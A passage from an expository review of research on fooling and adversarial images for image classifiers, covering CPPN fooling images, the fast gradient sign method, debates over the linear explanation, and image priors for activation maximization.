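Many CPPN images make some sense to a viewer who knows the label. The "starfish" image combines orange with a watery blue, the "baseball" is white with red stitches, and the "remote control" is covered with rows of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the search finds discriminative features, patterns that separate one class from the others, because these are enough to produce high confidence. For example, an image with red stitching on white need not be round to be classified as a baseball if no other class has red stitching.

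The images differed greatly between classes, which supports this. The search could have produced nearly the same picture for every class, since Szegedy and colleagues had shown that an invisible change can switch a label. Related classes shared a design within a single run, with similar images for three kinds of lizard and for three kinds of small dog. Another run found a different design for the same animals, so a class has several discriminative patterns, any of which may be enough for the network to assign the label. However, people easily see a resemblance when they already know the label, and researchers only later tested whether people could match such images to labels.

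Nguyen and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on what a viewer sees. Many CPPN images repeat an element, perhaps only because the encoding tends to make regular patterns. The researchers removed some of the copies by hand and ran the images through AlexNet again. In many cases the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had contributed to it. The researchers concluded that such networks learn low- and middle-level features more than the overall structure of objects, since a network that had learned the structure of a remote control should be less confident when the buttons repeat endlessly.

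### Images that fool several networks

If the patterns are features of a class rather than accidents of one network, other networks should respond to them too. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved CPPN images against each, and tested them on the other. The two ImageNet networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images on average, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance with 1000 classes. The two MNIST networks agreed on 46.0%, compared with about 10% by chance.

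Confidence transferred less well than labels. Only 6.1% of the ImageNet images received the same label with at least 99% confidence from both networks, compared with 27.3% for MNIST. When the ImageNet labels agreed, the network used in the search was more confident 96.6% of the time. Transfer also fell when the networks had different designs. AlexNet agreed on 20.7% of the images made for GoogLeNet, a deeper network, and GoogLeNet on 17.3% of those made for AlexNet. An optimized image therefore seems to combine patterns that several networks have learned with details that suit only one, and a person cannot tell them apart by looking.

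Evolved images could also fool several networks at once. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4000 generations, the median of these averages was 65.2%, and 231 classes had images with an average of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% confidence from each network.

### Adding a "fooling" class

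One possible remedy is to train the network to recognize fooling images as a separate class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with LeNet, adding an eleventh class of 6000 CPPN images and training a new network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved images to fool the new network, added 1000 of those to the extra class, and trained again.

By the fifteenth network, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images, yet evolution still produced images that the network classified with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it rose again each time.

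On ImageNet the same remedy seemed to work. Nguyen and colleagues added 9000 CPPN images as a 1001st class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and trained a new AlexNet. Another search for images that would fool this network reached a median confidence of 11.7%, compared with 88.1% before. The network's error rate on validation photographs stayed at 42.6%.

The researchers suspected that the new network had learned what CPPN pictures look like in general, so they tested it on 70 recognizable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. This suggests that the remedy failed on MNIST because CPPN patterns are harder to distinguish from pen strokes on a plain background than from photographs.

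A high score for the fooling class lowers the confidence in "starfish" even if the starfish score stays as high as before, so the fall to 11.7% doesn't show that the network had learned more about what starfish look like. Nguyen and colleagues report only the confidences, not the underlying scores. They also tested the new network only with more CPPN images, produced by a search no longer than the original.

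The remedy helped much less when Gupta and colleagues repeated it. The median confidence for CPPN images fell only from 90.81% to 83.97% on AlexNet, and it rose from 51.62% to 60.05% on ResNet-50. However, they retrained only the final layer, while Nguyen and colleagues had trained all the layers. A new final layer can only recombine the outputs of the units below it, and those units may not have separated CPPN images from photographs well enough.

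### Gradient ascent on the confidence

In their third search, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 2013 work of Simonyan and colleagues to find out how far gradient ascent can fool a network. Simonyan and colleagues had not reported the network's confidence in their class images. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average training image plus slight random noise, with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range, and followed the gradient until AlexNet's confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. The search reached this confidence for all 20 classes they show, and the images are mostly unrecognizable.

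Simonyan and colleagues maximized the class score minus a penalty on large pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues made two changes with different implications. They maximized the confidence instead of the class score, and at first they used no penalty.

The penalty is the easier one to assess, because Nguyen and colleagues put it back in further experiments. With a penalty, each step has the form

I ← (1 − γ)·I + η·∂P_c/∂I

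Here I is the image with the training mean subtracted, P_c is the confidence in class c, η is the step size, and γ is a small constant that pulls every pixel value towards the mean. The 2013 penalty has the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues tried three versions:

- With γ = 0.01 and nothing else, the pictures became more recognizable and the average confidence was 98.6%.
- With γ = 0.001, they also blurred the image slightly after every step and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero.
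- With smaller gradient steps and somewhat stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, but some of the pictures were clearer.

The network and the goal of raising its confidence in a chosen class stayed the same throughout. The penalties greatly changed how recognizable the pictures were, but in the first version they lowered confidence by little more than one percentage point. A picture can therefore receive high confidence whether or not it is recognizable, and the researcher's choice of penalty largely determines which kind of picture appears.

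This weakens but does not refute the premise that what one sees in an optimized image comes from the network and not from the search. Blurring and shrinking pixel values cannot produce a fox's ear, so the ears in a penalized picture must come from the network's weights. The penalty discards images made of fine noise and leaves those in which a person can see something. A class image shows one kind of pattern that the network responds to, but not how many other kinds there are. Starting the search from different random noise also led to visibly different pictures of the same class.

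The switch from score to confidence is harder to assess. Nguyen and colleagues showed at least that searching for high confidence can work, despite the tiny initial gradient that may have spoiled the attempts of Simonyan and colleagues.

Because of the switch, one could also object that the 2013 pictures may have had far higher class scores than the fooling images, and that visible dog faces perhaps appear only at such high scores. Confidence approaches its maximum as soon as one class score is well ahead of the others. If the 999 rival classes have equal scores, a lead of about 16 gives 99.99% confidence, and the gradient then almost vanishes. A search that maximizes the class score has no such stopping point.

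Later evidence counts against this defence. In an example from their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues maximized the activation of the "bell pepper" output with no penalty. The result was fine noise that no one would recognize as a pepper, although the network classified it as one. They describe such a search as treating all images, including static, as equally likely.

### Fragments, or pictures of what the network has learned

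The 2014 paper suggests two interpretations of these images. One is that they expose a defect in the network, which relies on discriminative fragments rather than the structure of whole objects. The other is that the CPPN search is a new way to visualize what a network has learned, and the variety of its pictures reflects the variety of features for each class.

The images are weak evidence for the claim about fragments. According to the 2019 survey, a search that changes pixels individually can easily add another scrap of pepper skin but can't easily arrange one whole pepper. It would probably produce scattered fragments even if the network also responded to whole objects. The removal test is better evidence, but it shows only that extra copies don't lower the confidence. A network might reward the correct arrangement of parts without penalizing repetition, because its training photographs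 never contained a remote control with far too many buttons.

Experiments on photographs test the claim more directly. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that cannot use the arrangement of an image's parts. Their network computes class scores for each small patch separately and averages them over the image, so a picture of five unconnected wheels can score higher as a bicycle than a photograph of a real one. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the network matched AlexNet, placing the correct label among its top five for 80.5% of photographs. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, it reached about 87.6%.

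This proves that fragments are enough for the task, but not that ordinary networks use only fragments. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, kept most of its accuracy on images with scrambled local features (79.4%, compared with 90.1% on the originals). Deeper networks combined information across larger distances.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured the scale of the image features that networks rely on. They cut photographs into a grid, shuffled the pieces and compared the accuracy with that on intact images. With nine pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. With 36 pieces, each about 37 pixels wide, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. When texture was smoothed away instead, the network kept 80%. It thus depended on the shapes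 of parts, and much less on how the parts fit together. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which may account for some of the loss. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% with the small pieces, so the weakness comes partly from the training.

The claim about fragments therefore holds up fairly well for networks of that period, if "fragment" means part of an object and not just a patch of texture. But discriminative features need not be parts a person would recognize. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that classifiers also treat image regions that are meaningless to people as strong evidence for a class.

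The claim that the images visualize what a network has learned is partly right too. If the search for "baseball" produces stitching that a separately trained network also classifies as a baseball, the stitching very probably reflects something both networks learned from photographs of baseballs. But for the same AlexNet, one search produced static, another regular patterns, and the third blurry shapes. The symmetry and repetition of the CPPN pictures come largely from the sine and Gaussian functions that generate them. If the stitched pattern counts as a picture of the network's features, it is also hard to dismiss the static, which received equally high confidence in 45 classes. Treating recognizable images as explanations and the rest as failures makes the conclusion about what the network has learned depend on the viewer's taste. Removing an element and measuring the confidence again is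 a better test because it works whether or not anyone recognizes the element.

### Why a high score does not require a recognizable object

Nguyen and colleagues traced the problem to the kind of model. AlexNet is a discriminative model: it learns p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X. A generative model learns the joint probability p(X, y), and therefore also p(X), how likely the image is in the first place. Bayes' rule shows what is missing from a discriminative model:

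p(y|X) = p(X|y)·p(y) / Σ_k p(X|k)·p(k)

The confidence depends only on how the classes compare, so it can be high even when none of them fits the image well. Suppose a pattern is so unlike a starfish that p(X|y)·p(y) is 10⁻⁹ for "starfish", but the total for all other classes is only 10⁻¹². The probability of "starfish" is then 99.9%. Even a perfect classifier would have to give this answer if it had to choose among the 1000 classes. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) points out that the class probabilities must add up to 1, while the likelihoods p(X|y) can all be low, which signals that the image belongs to no class.

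A discriminative classifier divides the space of images among its classes, and the region it assigns to "starfish" may be vastly larger than the part that starfish photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from every boundary, can receive very high confidence without being near any photograph. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for networks that, like AlexNet, set negative values to zero. When an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, the network eventually behaves as a linear function of α. The class scores then grow at different rates, so the gap between the highest score and the others widens and the network's confidence approaches 100%. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens for almost every x.

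Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues found that training a network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes for noise images, including the nearby images for which a search finds the highest confidence, can reduce its confidence on noise and unfamiliar images. An extra class can also help if it has the right form. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially constructed extra class comes to dominate the others far from the data. The "fooling" class of 2014 was learned from examples and had no such guarantee.

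Nguyen and colleagues hoped that generative models would be harder to fool, because users could distrust the label whenever the model gave the image a low probability, p(X). They couldn't test this because no generative model of the time could handle ImageNet. In 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the underlying assumption in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using models trained on smaller images. A model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The study did not include fooling images, but the result shows that a learned p(X) can fail to flag images that are obviously unlike the training data.

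The argument from Bayes' rule applies to confidence, which compares classes. It doesn't settle whether an unrecognizable image can also score high on an absolute measure. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenCLIP, which represents images and captions as lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. An image's similarity to one caption doesn't depend on the other captions. Starting from a white canvas, they changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time and kept each change that increased the similarity to a caption such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". After 50,000 attempts they had changed about 0.3% of the values, and the canvas looked blank apart from a few coloured dots. The average similarity to the intended caption was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. That caption ranked first among 1000 in 94.1% of cases.

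The method also worked on DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without labels or captions, where the intended class ranked first in 85.8% of cases. So the problem is not limited to softmax or to networks trained to sort images into fixed classes. When the researchers blended a dotted canvas with a real photograph of the same class, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering near the photograph. The encoder therefore matches the canvas to the class in a different way than it matches the photograph, and the dots are not a faint version of the photographed object.

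*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) connects fooling images to adversarial examples. It searches for an image that is at least a given distance from the original but keeps its label, whereas the usual search looks for the smallest change that alters the label. On CIFAR-10, the search turned photographs into coloured noise that the network still labelled correctly with almost 100% confidence. A separately trained network recognized only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. Detectors based on confidence caught none of these images. A detector that compared the network's internal activations with those for normal images caught all of them until Borji adapted the search to evade it.

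The discriminative argument explains why a network can give an unrecognizable image a high score, but not why it so often does, when it could spread its confidence over all 1000 classes. To explain this, Nguyen and colleagues cited Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who attributed the high scores to the networks' nearly linear behaviour and found that fooling images can be made without an elaborate search.

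## Why linear behaviour produces both kinds of error, 2014 to 2015

A network can label a bus "ostrich" or a patch of static as a digit. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that both errors occur because networks respond almost linearly to their input and an image contains a very large number of pixel values.

### Many small changes to a weighted sum

The argument starts with the simplest kind of classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Adding a change η to the image gives

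w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The way to raise the score most is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative, so that η = ε·sign(w). Each pixel value then contributes ε times the size of its weight. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by

w·η = ε·m·n

The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, but the total grows with n.

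AlexNet's input has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel value changes by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In a softmax, that multiplies the odds of this class against any class with an unchanged score by more than 36,000. If each pixel value changes by the same amount but in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel. The score then typically moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03, which changes the odds by roughly 3%. This is why noise did much less damage in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments than far smaller chosen changes did.

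Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear score depends only on the part of the image that lines up with its weights, even if a person would notice the rest of the image far more.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but its designers make it behave much like one because that makes training easier. A unit that sets negative values to zero is linear on either side of zero. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, but designers tune them to work mostly in the nearly straight middle part. If a network is close enough to linear around an image, its gradient can take the place of the weights, and a single step should be enough to fool it:

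η = ε·sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss (minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct label y), and θ is the network's weights. The program keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, and it replaces the repeated L-BFGS searches of 2013 with a single step.

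For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives exactly the most damaging change within the limit. One such model, which had a 1.6% error rate at telling 3s from 7s, misclassified 99% of the digits after a change with ε = 0.25.

The table shows the results for four other models. It also includes a second test on plain Gaussian noise. Noise has no correct label, so any confidence above 50% counts as an error.

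| Model and training data | Errors on altered images | Confidence in errors | Errors on noise | Confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Radial basis function network, MNIST | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 87.15% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 84.4% |

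*ε was 0.25 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Confidences are averages.*

Softmax regression has no hidden layer. Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the network as a whole consists of linear pieces.

The value of 0.25 used for the MNIST digits is a quarter of the range from black to white, and about four times the average size of the changes that Szegedy and colleagues found by searching. Goodfellow and colleagues defended a change this large on the grounds that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. For ImageNet, they demonstrated that an imperceptible change with ε = 0.007 could alter GoogLeNet's answer, but they gave no error rate.

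A radial basis function (RBF) network is much less linear. Each unit responds strongly near a learned centre, and its response fades with distance in every direction. The network mislabelled more than half of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. This supports the linear account, because the less linear model did not make confident errors. But RBF units generalize poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with similar units, every one that resisted the changes had a high error rate on its own training data.

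The fast method also made adversarial training practical. Half of the training loss came from ordinary digits and half from digits altered to fool the current network. This training cut the maxout network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and made its weights easier to interpret. Training with random changes of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, as one would expect if the effect depends on the direction of the change.

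### Why the same change fools different networks

Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial changes transfer between networks, but could not explain why. In the linear account, a change fools a network if it is large enough and points roughly along the gradient of the loss. Misclassified inputs should therefore fill wide regions, and two networks with similar gradients should fail on the same images.

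Goodfellow and colleagues took a handwritten 4 and added the sign pattern to it in varying amounts, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The ten class scores followed straight lines with a few bends. The correct class had the highest score only in a narrow interval around the original image, and the wrong answers on either side were stable over wide ranges.

That result came from one digit and one network. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this more systematically on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each one they looked for the smallest change that produced a wrong answer, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to a wrong answer grew slowly and smoothly, and generally stayed short between those directions too. In a normally trained network, even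 the fiftieth change was hard to see. This is strong evidence against the isolated "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed.

Wide regions explain why a second network also makes an error, but not why it often gives the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. They tested this by giving digits altered to fool the maxout network to softmax regression and an RBF network. When softmax regression and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time.

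The difference fits the hypothesis, although the RBF network's agreement is also well above the one in nine expected if wrong labels were evenly spread. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the RBF network also has a strong linear component, and they did not claim to explain every shared error. The test is less informative about ImageNet, where a linear classifier on raw pixels approximates a deep network much less well.

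### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin objected to the central formula. The change in the score grows with the number of pixels, but the score itself grows at the same rate if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 to 200 pixels on a side and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the changes needed to fool them were equally noticeable, although the larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

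Whether this objection holds depends on what the extra pixels contribute. An enlarged digit mostly repeats the same information, so the new pixels push the score the same way as the old ones. If the weights are random, the pixels' contributions partly cancel and the score grows only with √n, while the effect of a change aligned with the weights grows with n. Montanari and Wu (2022) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that, as the number of inputs grows, the probability that a single gradient step flips the answer of a network with random weights approaches 1, and the length of the step becomes negligible compared with the input. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient.

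However, random weights describe a network only before training. For trained networks, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared many image sizes and network designs and found that a large number of input dimensions is a fundamental factor in adversarial examples. It left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

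Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and to weight the right half evenly. Changing its answer requires turning the right half from black to white, which also changes the correct label. Linear behaviour and many pixels are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

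Their own explanation concerns the angle of the boundary between classes. Photographs vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary, almost every photograph keeps its label, but the boundary now passes very close to all of them. In one calculation, the variance of the data was a million times smaller in that direction than in the other, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed only 0.2% of the labels. This accounts for why training produces harmful weights, whereas the formula ε·m·n takes the weights as given.

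Other researchers tested whether networks are linear near photographs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where the straight line from an image to its altered version crosses from one linear piece of the network to another. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. The paper concluded that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear account. The gradient at a photograph is a poor guide to how far the loss will rise, but a one-step attack can still succeed if the loss rises far enough.

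A further problem is that adversarial training makes networks more linear. The same 2019 paper found up to five times fewer pieces along a line in networks trained to be robust, and Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries. If networks failed because they were too linear, one would expect the opposite. An inequality from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) helps to resolve this:

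|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ

Here ℓ is the loss, δ is the change to the image, and γ is the largest departure from a straight line within the permitted changes. The loss can rise sharply because the slope is steep or because the surface bends. A linear function with a gentle slope is robust, so the danger in ε·m·n comes from the total size of the weights, m·n, not from linearity itself.

Training can also remove one problem and create the other. In the same study, a CIFAR-10 network trained against a one-step attack labelled 84.42% of ordinary images correctly but none under a stronger attack, and its loss had become highly non-linear. A network trained against an eight-step attack labelled 46.03% correctly under the stronger attack. Goodfellow and colleagues measured their improvement to a 17.9% error rate with the same one-step attack they had trained against, so that figure may overstate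 how robust their network was.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the linear theory foundational but think it does not easily explain why attacks with many small steps work better than a single step. If the loss were exactly linear, one step would be the best possible attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism and propose interference between features as a possible main cause. The 2014 claim that has held up best is that many small changes, each in a harmful direction, add up to a large effect.

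### Confident labels for plain noise

The linear account also predicts fooling images. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights, so the most extreme scores should occur far from the training data. In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues tested this without searching for images that would fool the network. They generated 10,000 noise images, drawing each of the 784 pixel values independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The maxout network assigned a digit to 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Goodfellow and colleagues called such inputs rubbish class examples, a category that includes Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images.

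Softmax regression made the same kind of error on 59.8% of the noise images, so the problem does not require a deep network. Softmax is not the only cause either, because the maxout network still made errors on 68% of the noise images when it had a separate yes-or-no output for each digit instead of softmax.

The labels were very uneven. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives "5" and none of them "8". On CIFAR-10, about half were labelled "frog" and none "airplane". Nguyen and colleagues had tried the harder task of fooling a network for every class. Goodfellow and colleagues managed this on CIFAR-10 by adding one gradient step towards the desired class to noise, and they counted an attempt as successful if the network's confidence was at least 50%. The method worked on 75.3% of attempts on average, and on 24.7% for "airplane", the hardest class. A failed attempt matters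 little, since one can start again with new noise.

The researchers could train a maxout network to make no errors on plain noise, but changing the noise by one gradient step still fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues' "fooling" class had failed in a similar way on MNIST.

The noise test is weakened by its use of invalid images, since half of the pixel values are negative. The proof by Hein and colleagues that confidence approaches 100% far from the data has the same limitation. The proof relies on the network having finitely many linear pieces, each of them convex. A ray that leaves a piece can therefore never re-enter it, so it must eventually stay in one, where the class scores are exactly linear. But for RBF networks, Hein and colleagues proved that confidence is spread almost evenly over the classes far from all the training data.

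They also tested ordinary noise within the valid range, which got an average top confidence of 46.3% from an MNIST network and 82.5% from a CIFAR-10 network, so the values outside the range probably explain part of the 98.35%. But when they scaled up noise until the network was 99.9% confident and then clipped the values back into range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

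ImageNet classifiers are harder to fool with plain noise. In *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), Inception-v4 assigned its five most probable classes a combined average probability of only 19.6% on random noise. Fooling these classifiers therefore requires a search, but the search can be simple. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until a ResNet-50 assigned the chosen class at least 80% confidence. The resulting images still looked like noise. By one measure, they varied along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs of a class. Each search began from different noise, so this mainly shows that images classified with high confidence lie near noise of every kind, not that the network assigns everything between those images to the class.

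### What the noise implies about fooling images

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the search algorithms used by Nguyen and colleagues were "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. They attributed the "rich geometric structure" of the evolved images to the priors built into the search, since images without that structure fool networks just as well.

This undermines the premise that what appears in an optimized image comes from the network. If a network assigns confident labels to vast numbers of images, requiring high confidence rules out very little. Whether the picture is a regular pattern or static depends mostly on which of those images the search can reach. Salvatore and colleagues' results for CLIP, which compares images with captions, are an extreme case. They used a caption of random letters, so there was no concept for the image to show, and their search found noise that matched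 it with a similarity of at least 0.6. Photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption that describes them.

This weakens both interpretations of fooling images. If static can receive the same confidence as a pattern of red stitching, the stitched image does not show that the network depends on stitching to recognize a baseball. And if different runs produce different patterns for the same class, the variety may reflect what CPPNs can draw as much as what features the network has learned.

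The network still affects the pictures. A CPPN can draw red stitching on white as easily as orange on blue, and only the network's confidence links the first to "baseball" and the second to "starfish". Differences between the pictures that the same search produces for different classes are therefore better evidence about the network than the pictures' general look.

### The "Potemkin village"

Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote that adversarial examples suggest that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts built to impress visitors, because it works well on naturally occurring images but fails on images that are improbable in the data. This contradicts Le and colleagues' view that a unit had learned "the concept of faces", and Simonyan and colleagues'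 view that a class image shows a network's "notion of a class".

The flaw was not peculiar to single networks or to discriminative models. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% on digits altered to fool all of them together. A generative model that misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits was wrong on 97.5% of altered ones, which counts against Nguyen and colleagues' hope that generative models would be harder to fool. (They had fooling images in mind, which this test did not include.)

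But the evidence doesn't fully support the comparison. A score can depend on real features of baseballs in photographs and still give absurd results on other images, as the linear account would lead us to expect. The errors show that the network has not learned what to exclude from a class, but it may still have learned something about what belongs in it.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with enough hidden units could represent a function that resists adversarial changes, but that ordinary training does not require the network to learn one. Activation maximization can move far from the training images, so researchers had to find ways to keep the search close to them in order to get recognizable pictures.

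## Recognizable pictures through image priors, 2014 to 2017

By 2015, several studies had shown that a search for high activations tends to produce unrecognizable images. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that such a search could still produce useful visualizations if a suitable image prior pushed it towards images that look like natural photographs. Three of the five researchers, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, had written the 2014 paper on fooling images.

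In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) argued for using priors because people use classifiers on natural images, so what a classifier does on other images is of comparatively little interest. With a prior, the search is for the natural-looking image that most excites a unit, rather than for whichever image excites it most. The result therefore depends on the method's definition of natural-looking.

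### Where the noise comes from

Without a prior, the search fills the image with fine patterns whose pixel values change sharply over short distances, called high frequencies. The two main explanations for these patterns both concern the gradient.

Yosinski and colleagues proposed a tentative hypothesis to explain why gradient searches produce too much fine detail. Photographs have much more contrast in their large shapes than in their fine detail, so first-layer filters for broad edges produce larger activations than filters for fine edges. The average activation was 90 for the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies and 5.4 for the five with the highest. A second-layer unit that combines both kinds may need larger weights for the fine filters so that their small activations affect its output. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient at the pixels contains too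 much fine detail. In a photograph, small activations offset the large weights, but a search can add unlimited fine detail.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert pointed instead to the design of the networks as a cause of the noise. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide but move 4 pixels at a time. Along any row, three of every four pixels therefore lie under three filter positions, and the fourth lies under only two. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from these positions, so it varies in a regular grid even if grids do not especially activate the unit. Pooling has a similar effect because it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. Olah and colleagues thought these operations were an important part of the cause, but did not claim to understand the noise fully.

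The two explanations are compatible. Testing a network with no pooling and no skipped positions would help tell them apart, since only the 2015 hypothesis predicts noise in such a network.

### Total variation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, worked on a related problem called inversion. They gave a network a photograph, recorded the activations Φ₀ in one layer, and searched from random noise for an image x that produces the same activations. Leaving out some scaling, they minimized

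||Φ(x) − Φ₀||² / ||Φ₀||² + λ·R(x)

The main part of the prior R is total variation, which compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

R(x) = Σ_ij ((x_{i,j+1} − x_ij)² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_ij)²)^(β/2)

A second part discourages extreme pixel values. The exponent β determines how the penalty on differences between neighboring pixels treats edges. With β = 1, a change from dark to light along a row gets the same penalty whether it is sudden or gradual, so sharp edges survive, but isolated spikes also remained in the pictures. With β = 2, a change spread evenly over ten pixels gets only a tenth of the penalty of a sudden one. This removed the spikes but washed out the edges, a tradeoff Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted.

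Inversion has an advantage over class images because the target activations are known, so one can measure how closely the result matches them. For the last layer of a copy of AlexNet, the average error was 5.3% with a weak total variation penalty and 8.5% with one a hundred times stronger. (An error of 100% is the typical distance between the activations for two different photographs.) Mahendran and Vedaldi still chose the strong penalty for the deep layers because its pictures were easier to interpret. When they lowered the penalty considerably, the inversions remained very accurate but barely resembled natural images. Many different images therefore produce almost the same activations, and the prior determines which of them a viewer sees.

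Their 2016 paper also tested the effect on people. Thirteen participants who did not know this research saw pairs of inversions made with no prior, a weak one or a strong one, and chose the picture whose content was easier to understand. Using a prior helped at every layer tested, and a strong prior helped most at the deepest. The participants did not have to say anything about the network, so the study confirms only that priors make pictures easier to read.

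### Decay, blur and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues returned to activation maximization. They alternated gradient steps with a small clean-up of the image:

x ← r(x + η·∂a/∂x)

Here a is the activation of the chosen unit, η is the step size, and r is any operation that makes the image slightly more regular. This is more flexible than subtracting a penalty, because some useful operations do not correspond to the gradient of any penalty. They used four:

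- Decay shrinks every pixel value slightly, like the penalty of Simonyan and colleagues.
- Blurring smooths the image every few steps and so removes high frequencies.
- The first kind of clipping sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero, so that regions the unit does not need stay blank.
- The second kind of clipping sets the pixels that contribute least to the activation to zero.

Measuring every pixel's contribution exactly would mean rerunning the network once for each pixel, with that pixel removed. Yosinski and colleagues instead estimated each contribution by multiplying each of the pixel's three colour values by its gradient, adding the products and taking the absolute value of the sum.

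Too much of any one operation could spoil the picture or make the search fail. To find a good combination, they generated images with 300 random settings, looked at the results and kept four settings that complemented each other. One of the four produced most of the published pictures. It used very weak decay, a slight blur every fourth step and no clipping. They reported that a viewer can nearly always guess a unit's class from a set of its pictures.

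### Jitter and multiple scales

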